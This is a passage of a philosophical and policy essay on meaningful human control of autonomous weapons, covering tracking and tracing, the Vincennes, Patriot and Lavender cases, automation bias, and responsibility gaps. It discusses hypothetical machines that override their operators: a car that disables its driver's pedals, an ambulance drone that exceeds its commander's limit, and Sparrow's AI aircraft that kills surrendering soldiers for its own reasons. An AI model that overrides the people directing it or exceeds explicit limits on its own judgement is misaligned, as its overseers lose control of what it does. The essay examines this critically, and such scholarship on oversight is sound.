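Designers, commanders and society will sometimes want different things from a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons it responds to be human ones. A system may disregard its operator in some situations if it responds well enough to the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or legislators. They acknowledge that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question, so two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

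Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules as an example of how a machine could settle such conflicts:

1. Respond to a near reason if, and only if, it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the near reasons that this allows, respond to the nearest.

They illustrate the rules with two fictional drivers. Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives herself home through fog. The car lets her steer until she heads towards a wreck she can't see, then swerves around it, because her intention to go straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck with his autopilot on. He is tired and tries to accelerate past, but the car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. The legal duty to rescue overrides both his immediate intention and his plan.

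Mecacci and Santoni de Sio aren't necessarily recommending a car like John's, and they note that other rules could give more weight to the driver's freedom. The two rules have more serious problems when applied to weapons. More distant reasons aren't always better. If a government orders attacks on hospitals and an operator tries to abort one, the rules would override the operator's intention because it is the nearest reason. The rules could also let a machine exceed an explicit limit to serve a larger purpose, as the uncrewed ambulance in the story by Hepworth and colleagues did when it exceeded its commander's threshold to save a soldier.

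A better rule for weapons would treat starting an attack differently from stopping one. The law could limit what a commander may order, the commander could add stricter limits, and anyone in the chain with relevant information could stop an attack. That would work for the radar-hunting munition, since the air force can usually attack again later. It would work less well for a ship's defences against missiles, where stopping an interception by mistake could kill the crew.

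### The wicked commander

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war but uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants for the commander's own reasons, and the commander fully understands it. They say such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

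The verdict is partly right, since a murderer controls the knife and a war criminal should not escape blame by claiming that the weapon was out of control. But it also has the strange consequence that an air force could improve human control of its weapons by choosing less scrupulous commanders. In the refugee case, the munition failed the tracking condition because its commander cared about the refugees and it could not respond to that concern. If a commander who didn't care had launched the same munition at the same radar, it would have tracked that commander's reasons well.

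One way to avoid this is to count the refugees' safety as a relevant moral reason whether or not the commander cares about it. The callous commander's munition then fails tracking as well, but so, it seems, does the weapon in the original example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can't easily hold that the munition fails tracking and the original weapon passes.

### Veluwenkamp's objection

In 2022 the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp traced this kind of problem to an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not anyone notices it. A driver who takes an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had written mostly about intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

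Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason, the craving, but can't respond to the good reasons for stopping, so under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the addict lacks control. On this reading, a weapon that responds only to a wicked commander's motives isn't under meaningful human control.

The correction creates another problem, which concerns how tracking helps to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp's argument runs as follows:

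1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its defenders give tracking an important part in this, since the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. Some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everyone alike.
4. If those theories are right, a system that tracks normative reasons doesn't track any particular person's reasons, so tracking can't help to identify who is responsible.

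For a utilitarian, the refugees' suffering is equally a reason for the commander, the engineer and a stranger to spare them. The account therefore seems to need agent-relative reasons (reasons that belong to a particular person), such as a parent's reason to look after their own child. It would be awkward if a standard for designing weapons depended on settling a dispute in moral theory.

Baum and colleagues reply that people have many reasons because of their roles. The research leader must keep unpublished manuscripts confidential as a member of a particular institution, even if the underlying moral reason applies to everyone. An agent that follows this rule is tracking the research leader's reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply covers only cases where somebody holds such a role.

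Armies assign people roles, so this limit matters little for weapons. The reply still doesn't always single out one person, because the roles of planner, lawyer and commander may all carry a duty to spare the refugees. Veluwenkamp prefers a simpler solution, in which tracking establishes only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone identifies who is responsible. This seems the better solution. Under it, the wicked commander's weapon fails tracking, but the commander is still to blame, because tracing identifies them as responsible.

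### When reasons don't settle the choice

Requiring a machine to track only normative reasons can be too strict outside war. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where they will gamble away their child's college fund. The reason for the trip is terrible, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. People are entitled to make some bad choices, and a car that drove only to sensible destinations would be controlling its owner. This problem doesn't arise for munitions, because nobody thinks a weapon should serve a commander's bad reasons out of respect for the commander's freedom.

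Kozlovski's main objection applies to weapons as well. Sometimes a person has good reasons for each of two options, and neither option is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. In such a case, a system could identify every relevant reason, weigh them all correctly and still have no answer. Kozlovski argues that neither restricting the reasons to normative ones nor ordering them from near to distant solves this.

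The radar-hunting munition would face such a choice if it found two enemy radars, one of more military value and the other further from a road. Its software might pick the stronger signal, which has nothing to do with either consideration. One response, based on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work, is that in such cases a person can make one option right for them by committing to it. It isn't obvious that a machine can do this for someone. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research, but a modest remedy for weapons is to have a person make the choice, even if reasons alone don't dictate it. The commander could choose the tie-breaking rule before launch, or the munition could refer the choice to a person if it has a communications link.

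### Four properties for designers

Engineers can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translated the two conditions into four properties that a team can design for:

- People have explicitly defined the situations in which the system may morally operate, and the system stays within them. The technical name is a "moral operational design domain".
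- The people and the machine have suitable and compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
- The responsibility that each person carries matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- A clear link connects what the machine does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

For the munition, the first property would require restrictions beyond the boundary of the search area, which might exclude any place where refugees are likely to stop. The second could mean that the software's map shows the same protected sites as the commander's map. Under the third, the air force could not blame an operator who could only watch. The fourth would require a record linking each dive to the person who approved its target profile and limits.

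Designers in other fields have taken up similar requirements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the third property to software teams, so that people who contribute code aren't blamed for release decisions they had no power over. It acknowledges that no strong evidence yet supports this practice. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies tracking and tracing to people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies. Its requirements include human and institutional control over the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classification. One such classification might be a drone's labelling of a person in the rubble as alive or dead, which an operator with authority over the flight path could easily overlook.

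### Measuring tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, which suggests that a system either meets them or doesn't. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts both conditions to scientific research, finds it unclear whether the two philosophers meant control to be all or nothing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat the conditions as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees. Their view fits the munition better, because its chance of a wrong acceptance fell from about 30% to one in 800 between the two missions but did not reach zero.

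If control comes in degrees, it needs to be measured. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes an earlier method that gives automated vehicles a score for tracing. The method identifies the people who could influence the vehicle and estimates how much meaningful control each can exert. Scores make designs easier to compare, but they don't show how much control is enough. A single total could also hide cases where an engineer understands the system but a commander feels responsible for it.

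George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure control while people were driving. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that pushed back. The simulated car travelled at 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic. On every automated run, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. In one mode, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, a firm enough push by the driver switched off the automation's steering until the driver let go.

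After each run, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 a set of statements based on the four properties, such as whether they had sufficient control and whether they felt responsible. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering conflicted with the automation's. They commented that resistance from the wheel and mismatched intentions reduced their sense of control, while gentle guidance that matched their intentions improved it.

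George and colleagues present these results as preliminary evidence for their method, because the drivers were few and all came from the university's community. A more serious limitation is that the ratings measure how much control people feel they have. The commander who thought the munition could recognise people everywhere would have given it high ratings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also describes interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features about tracking and tracing. It suggests similar interviews about coding agents, which could ask, for instance, when users believe that a person must approve a change. Answers to that question would be more useful than ratings, because a researcher could compare them with what the agent does.

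An air force could test the munition in a similar way. Engineers would change one fact at a time on a test range, by adding a civilian transmitter, parking a bus beside the radar or altering the list of protected sites, and record how often the munition's behaviour changed as it should. They would also ask the commander to predict the result of each trial. The munition's success rate would measure tracking, and the commander's errors would reveal gaps in the understanding that tracing requires. But engineers can vary only the facts they think of, so a munition could pass every trial and still depend on something they hadn't tested.

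## Do the people who supervise weapons actually control them?

People who supervise weapons often have less control than their position suggests. In the three cases below, one of which is disputed, someone had formal power to stop an attack but lacked the time, facts or training to see that they should. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, is part of the explanation. It can't explain everything, because in the earliest case the crew made the mistake even though the computer had the right data.

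### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire and turned the firing key.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the events from the USS Vincennes's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. One operator's equipment picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The signal appeared only briefly and may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since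 the operator had pointed the equipment at the airfield and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. From then on, the air-defence team treated the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

Rogers planned to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. At that distance the ship's air-defence adviser asked to fire, but Rogers held back because the ship had detected no radar emissions to confirm the threat. A crew member then began reporting, with growing agitation, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The tapes show that it was climbing throughout and had reached 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it. The adviser passed on the report without looking at the console in front of them, which would have shown the altitude increasing. The large screens that Rogers relied on couldn't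 display altitude in real time.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the ship's first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. Rogers, the captain, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, spent most of that time directing the gun battle, and had less than a minute for the final decision. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision. Rogers could refuse to fire, and had already done so once, but did not have a correct picture of the aircraft.

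Two senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was also heading straight for the ship and ignoring radio warnings. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner.

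Crowe found no culpable conduct on board and held Iran principally responsible. Crist had issued the adviser a letter of censure, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn. The American military was judging its own ship, so the tapes deserve more weight than the verdicts on blame.

The failure on the Vincennes was almost the opposite of automation bias. The adviser later said that they had reacted to people they knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant little at that moment. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit. Keeping a person in charge of firing doesn't protect against this, and a crew that trusted its computer more might have done better.

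### One minute at a Patriot battery

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system's semi-automatic mode keeps an operator in the loop, while its automatic mode leaves the operator only a veto. The US Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War because incoming ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to control each step.

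On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, so it didn't reply when Patriot interrogated it.

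The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming towards them and had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no data link to headquarters. The British board of inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting might also have helped, since the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed the existing rules.

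After this, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned them to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile in the area it searched, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

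The safeguard was supposed to give the officer an extra decision, but it had turned a preparatory order into an order to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The missile could still have been aborted in flight, and an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting it. Hawley considers that unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

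Figures from the war help explain why the crews trusted Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The system hit two friendly aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights, so most operators would never have seen it make such a mistake. But American units fired on only 11 targets, so the two aircraft made up 18% of their engagements. A system that identifies nearly everything correctly can still be wrong in a large share of its attacks if genuine targets are rare enough.

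Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier trials had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but the developers had not fully fixed it and crews didn't learn about it in training. The army's own board of inquiry objected to giving such a lethal system to crews "trained to such a limited standard". Patriot officers had also spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had deteriorated.

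American policy required "positive human control" over such systems throughout this period. In Hawley's experience this requirement had little effect, because developers and commanders treated it as met when somebody was sitting at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

More human control also made Patriot less able to stop missiles, however. Patriot had engaged all nine of the threatening missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. After the second accident, the US Air Force allowed no Patriot launch without its specific permission, which is often too slow against a ballistic missile. Patriot hit no more friendly aircraft, but it launched no more interceptors either. No further missiles came, so nobody found out how many people would have died because of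 the delay.

### Twenty seconds per name

An Israeli system called Lavender reportedly helped choose people as targets in Gaza. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored nearly everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

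Lavender, as described, falls outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon because people approve each strike, as they do in the rapid-approval system. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and having "zero added value as a human". When the machine chose a junior suspect, officers were only required to check that the target was a man, which they often did by listening to a voice. Any approval was still subject to an estimate of civilian harm. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, the reporter Yuval Abraham said this practice lasted many months.

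That check could catch a mistake only when the person Lavender had marked was a woman. The officers described men who had been marked by mistake, such as a civil defence worker whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's, or a son who had been given his father's phone. Reviewers didn't have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why a person had scored highly.

The army reportedly approved this use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90% of them correctly linked to Hamas. At a 10% error rate, an officer who approves fifty names has about one chance in 200 of approving no wrong ones, if errors are independent. The rate also applied to the cut-off score in use when the army took the sample. One officer said they lowered the cut-off on days without enough targets, which would normally raise the share of errors.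 Another said the training data had included civil defence workers, so people may also have disagreed about what counted as an error.

It is less clear whether reviewers could refuse. They formally gave the approval, but the sources said that the army asked them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, and that superiors shouted for more targets. Time added to the pressure. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take 18 people roughly a year of full-time work. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes critics who think the purpose of such systems is to produce more targets, not to choose them more carefully.

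The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it denied using any artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The military's rules require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

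The two accounts conflict over what the software does but are easier to reconcile on supervision, because the denial mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers described what happened on their shifts. Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, but they are anonymous, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the systems. The army's records of how long analysts kept each file open, and how often they rejected a name, would do much to settle the matter.

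One officer defended the practice, saying a statistical method was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Anger can distort a person's judgement, but that is a reason to check people's decisions as well as the machine's. The officer's defence also doesn't cover the choices that people reportedly made themselves, including permission to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior suspect. The IDF contradicts that report, saying it assesses strikes case by case.

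### Too much trust and too little

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias to include relying on a system even when other information contradicts it. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement. Simply encouraging distrust doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor who overrules a correct warning about an incoming missile can get a crew killed.

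Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both mistakes in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries whose AI industries differ in size. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a convenient theory after seeing the results. Participants did an identification task with advice from a person or an AI system, and the researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

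Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. People who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

A short introductory course could therefore lead wary beginners to trust the machine too much. This is an inference, because the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake, so the results are better evidence of which groups tend to trust AI too much than of how often a Patriot crew would.

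Horowitz (2026), writing about AI and nuclear stability, expects people to become less prone to automation bias as they learn about AI and gain experience with it. The US Army's experience with the Patriot missile system is a reason not to rely on this. The army had used Patriot in combat in 1991, and Hawley says its apparent success made the army complacent. Most crews had seen only the system's successes, and experience helps if it includes the machine's failures.

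The operators' psychology also doesn't explain the whole problem. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology itself. But the two were hard to separate at the Patriot battery, because a less trusting crew would still have had one minute, a misleading symbol and no data link.

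### How to tell whether a supervisor is in control

Many rules depend on a human reviewer to catch a machine's errors. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites Ben Green's review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which found that the policies often give people tasks that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. A British parliamentary committee concluded in September 2026 that a person's presence in the loop isn't enough to count as meaningful involvement. It wanted reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

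An armed force could test a supervisor's control directly by planting errors in realistic drills and counting how many the supervisor rejects. It would also have to count how many correct proposals the supervisor rejects. In such a drill, for example, a system might propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Strikes approved | Share of strikes that are wrong |
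|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Rejects half at random | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 500 | 10% |
| Has useful information | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 830 | 2.4% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is exercising judgement. Someone who rejects half the targets at random prevents many strikes without making the remaining ones more accurate. A reviewer improves accuracy only by rejecting a larger share of the wrong targets than of the right ones.

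Such a test needs many trials. If a crew catches 18 of 20 planted errors, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. The errors must also come as a surprise. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board's full report after the Patriot accidents called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley found that crews had been practising routines instead.

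If a supervisor does badly, further trials can show why. Testers would check whether supervisors have enough *time* by measuring how long they have between the alert and the last moment when anyone can stop the strike, and comparing that with how long trained people need to make the relevant check. Twenty seconds was enough to glance at a console on the Vincennes, but it is far too short to establish whether a man in Gaza belongs to an armed group.

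*Workload* explains at least part of why nobody took that glance. Crist recommended that the US Navy include peak overload and stress in its battle simulations and measure their effect on the crew. Testers could run the same scenario twice, once with the air threat alone and once with a gun battle as well. If the crew catches nine in ten planted errors in the first run and four in ten in the second, the added workload has made it miss five more in every ten.

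The supervisor also needs *information* that doesn't just repeat the machine's conclusion. The missile symbol on the Patriot crew's display only repeated it. A good test would hide the machine's recommendation and ask the supervisor to classify the target from everything else on the screen. If supervisors do no better than chance, their approval can't be much of a check on the machine.

Stopping a drill to ask the operator what the system will do next would measure *training* better than counting hours in a classroom. An officer who couldn't say what would happen when the launchers returned to ready would fail that test, however many courses they had completed. Kahn and colleagues recommend changes to design and procedures alongside training, and in this case a clear display of the firing mode might have helped as much as another week of lessons.

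*Authority to refuse* is the hardest of the five to test in a drill, because the obstacles are often social. Auditors would learn more from records of real operations. They could check how often supervisors refuse, whether refusals fall when headquarters demands more targets, and what happens to the careers of people who refuse often. If a system is known to be wrong one time in ten and its reviewers almost never reject a proposal, the reviewers either can't recognise the errors or don't feel free to act on them. Planting errors would help auditors tell which.

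### When nobody could supervise well enough

Even a rested, well-trained crew may fail at some tasks. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years working with Patriot, Hawley thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. People are bad at staying alert for rare events and at forming a full picture of a situation just when they need to step in.

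If this is right, adding another person to watch the screen won't help much, and people have to exercise more of their control before the emergency. In the Tornado case, the software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because its designers had based it on the many types available worldwide. The UK Ministry of Defence reports that the board of inquiry wanted a description based on the threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. Neither measure would have depended on anyone noticing an error within a minute. But a narrower description might miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, so somebody would have to judge that risk in advance.

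## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people?

Usually the commander who launched the weapon has to answer for the deaths, and designers, planners or regulators may share the blame. But some philosophers argue that weapons could become so autonomous that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of the deaths they cause. This is called a responsibility gap, and on one influential view it makes using such weapons unjust.

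### The argument in seven steps

Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap*, using mostly civilian examples. In one, the lifts in an office tower learn from passengers' movements where to wait. One day they leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Normally the operator is responsible if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But no manual can describe what the lifts will do after months of learning. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors, so a mistake doesn't show that the programmer did anything wrong. Matthias didn't want to give up such machines, and concluded that morality and law would have to adapt.

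In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war and drew a harsher conclusion. In his example, an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not malfunctioned. It knows that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge.

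Put together, the two arguments run as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it.
3. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon don't control whom it kills.
4. The commander who launches it doesn't control this either.
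5. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because nobody can punish a machine.
6. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
7. Therefore, it is wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons in war.

Sparrow's main reason for the opening premise is respect for the enemy. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow objects to weapons that typically have this result, and thinks the same objection explains part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

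### Which weapons does the argument cover?

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. It is about future machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, and can revise them. Sparrow concedes that existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The radar-hunting munition has nothing like beliefs or values, so its commander is in much the same position as an artillery officer whose shells may land off target.

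Sparrow expects future weapons to resemble child soldiers. Child soldiers make real choices, so the adults who send them to fight don't fully control them, but the children don't understand enough to deserve full blame. Simpson and Müller (2015) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that this comparison supports the opposite conclusion, that someone is responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Kony and the other adults in charge were plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, as when a driving instructor hands a learner the car keys and walks away.

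This argument is convincing when the people in charge know that the child or machine isn't competent. It is less convincing when a commander has good evidence that a weapon is reliable but the evidence turns out to be wrong, because relying on good evidence isn't negligent.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard 2018) rejects any middle ground between a tool and a responsible agent. If a weapon really makes decisions, it should be held responsible for them. If it only carries out decisions that people have already made, those people are responsible. Children are a counterexample to the general claim, since they can make decisions without being fully responsible for them. Robillard's view seems right for current weapons, but it leaves the difficulty that people can write rules without foreseeing all their consequences. The engineers who wrote the munition's target profile, for example,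 never decided that it should dive on an airport.

Few people defend blaming the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make whoever is punished suffer in a way that others would take seriously, and that destroying a robot or docking its wages wouldn't do this. A machine that could suffer in this way would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put someone at risk.

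### Programmers and the chain of command

Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming programmers. First, if they have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, the buyer takes on that risk. But then responsibility has only moved to the buyer. Second, if the weapon learns from experience, holding programmers responsible for its later behaviour would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. But engineers can test a weapon before releasing it and stop it from learning afterwards, which parents can't do with their children. Even Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning.

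In 2013 Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow that responsibility in armed forces is normally shared. Superiors set the limits within which their subordinates act, and politicians set limits for the superiors, so no single person needs to have controlled everything that led to a death. This undermines the assumption that one person must bear all the responsibility.

Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody who deserves serious blame, because each person involved may have made only a small mistake, or none. When the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003, software, training, missing communications equipment and a fault on the aircraft all contributed, and American investigators found no negligence by the crew. Schulzke's reply therefore works best when an armed force has assigned duties in advance, so that somebody is clearly at fault if, for example, a battery goes into action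 without its communications equipment.

### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have enough of it. On Himmelreich's account, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order for which both of these hold:

- If the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
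- If the commander didn't give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test, the commander of the radar-hunting munition doesn't control whether it hits a particular radar in the south, since in some similar situations the same order would lead to a strike in the north or to no strike. But the commander does control whether there is any risk of a strike, because without the order the munition stays on its launcher. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to meet the control condition for responsibility.

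Two examples support this. In the first, a killer has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. The head may not deserve blame, but has to explain why the attempt was worth the risk. Philosophers call this being answerable. Himmelreich claims only that commanders are answerable, not that they are always to blame.

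The distinction resolves much of the dispute. The munition's commander must answer for the risk of a wrong strike on both the narrow mission (about one in 800) and the wide one (about 30%), but only the wide mission looks reckless. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome must be before a commander no longer has to answer for it.

Responsibility also requires foresight. Himmelreich thinks commanders usually have it, because everyone knows that weapons make mistakes, and armed forces test them before use. Matthias would object that statistics don't guarantee the absence of errors. In Matthias's example, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't establish who is responsible when one fails.

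Matthias requires too much foresight here, since people routinely answer for risks that they know only as percentages, but Himmelreich requires too little. The commander who wrongly believed that the munition could recognise people everywhere surely knew that machines sometimes fail, but not that this one failed when people were under canvas. It would be unfair to blame them for not foreseeing this failure if nobody had told them about it and they'd had no reason to ask.

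### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Engineers already have a way of assigning responsibility for systems that can't be perfect. Simpson and Müller call the reliability that a system ought to have its "tolerance level". A bridge, for instance, may have to carry vehicles of up to five tons and survive an earthquake of a certain strength. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If rain expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to build it any stronger could do more good elsewhere.

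Simpson and Müller would divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the munition.

| Who | Bridge | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Sets the required strength and inspects the work | Sets an acceptable rate of wrong strikes and tests the model |
| Engineer | Builds to that strength | Builds to that rate |
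| User | Keeps to the weight limit | Launches only in approved conditions |

A single wrong strike may not reveal whether anyone failed in their duty. Simpson and Müller compare this with a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug exceeds that limit. If the authorities tolerate one wrong strike in 500 launches of the munition, a weapon that just met this standard would make an average of four in 2,000 launches. If it made ten, investigators should suspect the weapon or the way the air force was using it, because a weapon that met the standard would have less than a 1% chance of making ten or more.

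Civilians might reasonably object to any tolerance above zero, since they never agreed to the risk and the other side's soldiers get most of the benefit. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously. They discuss a policy that cuts expected deaths in a population of 20 million from 40 to 11 but raises the risk fivefold for one million people, and they consider it objectionable to make some people less safe for the sake of others. They therefore allow autonomous weapons only if civilians on the enemy's side would face less risk than from an all-human force and the risk is as low as technology permits.

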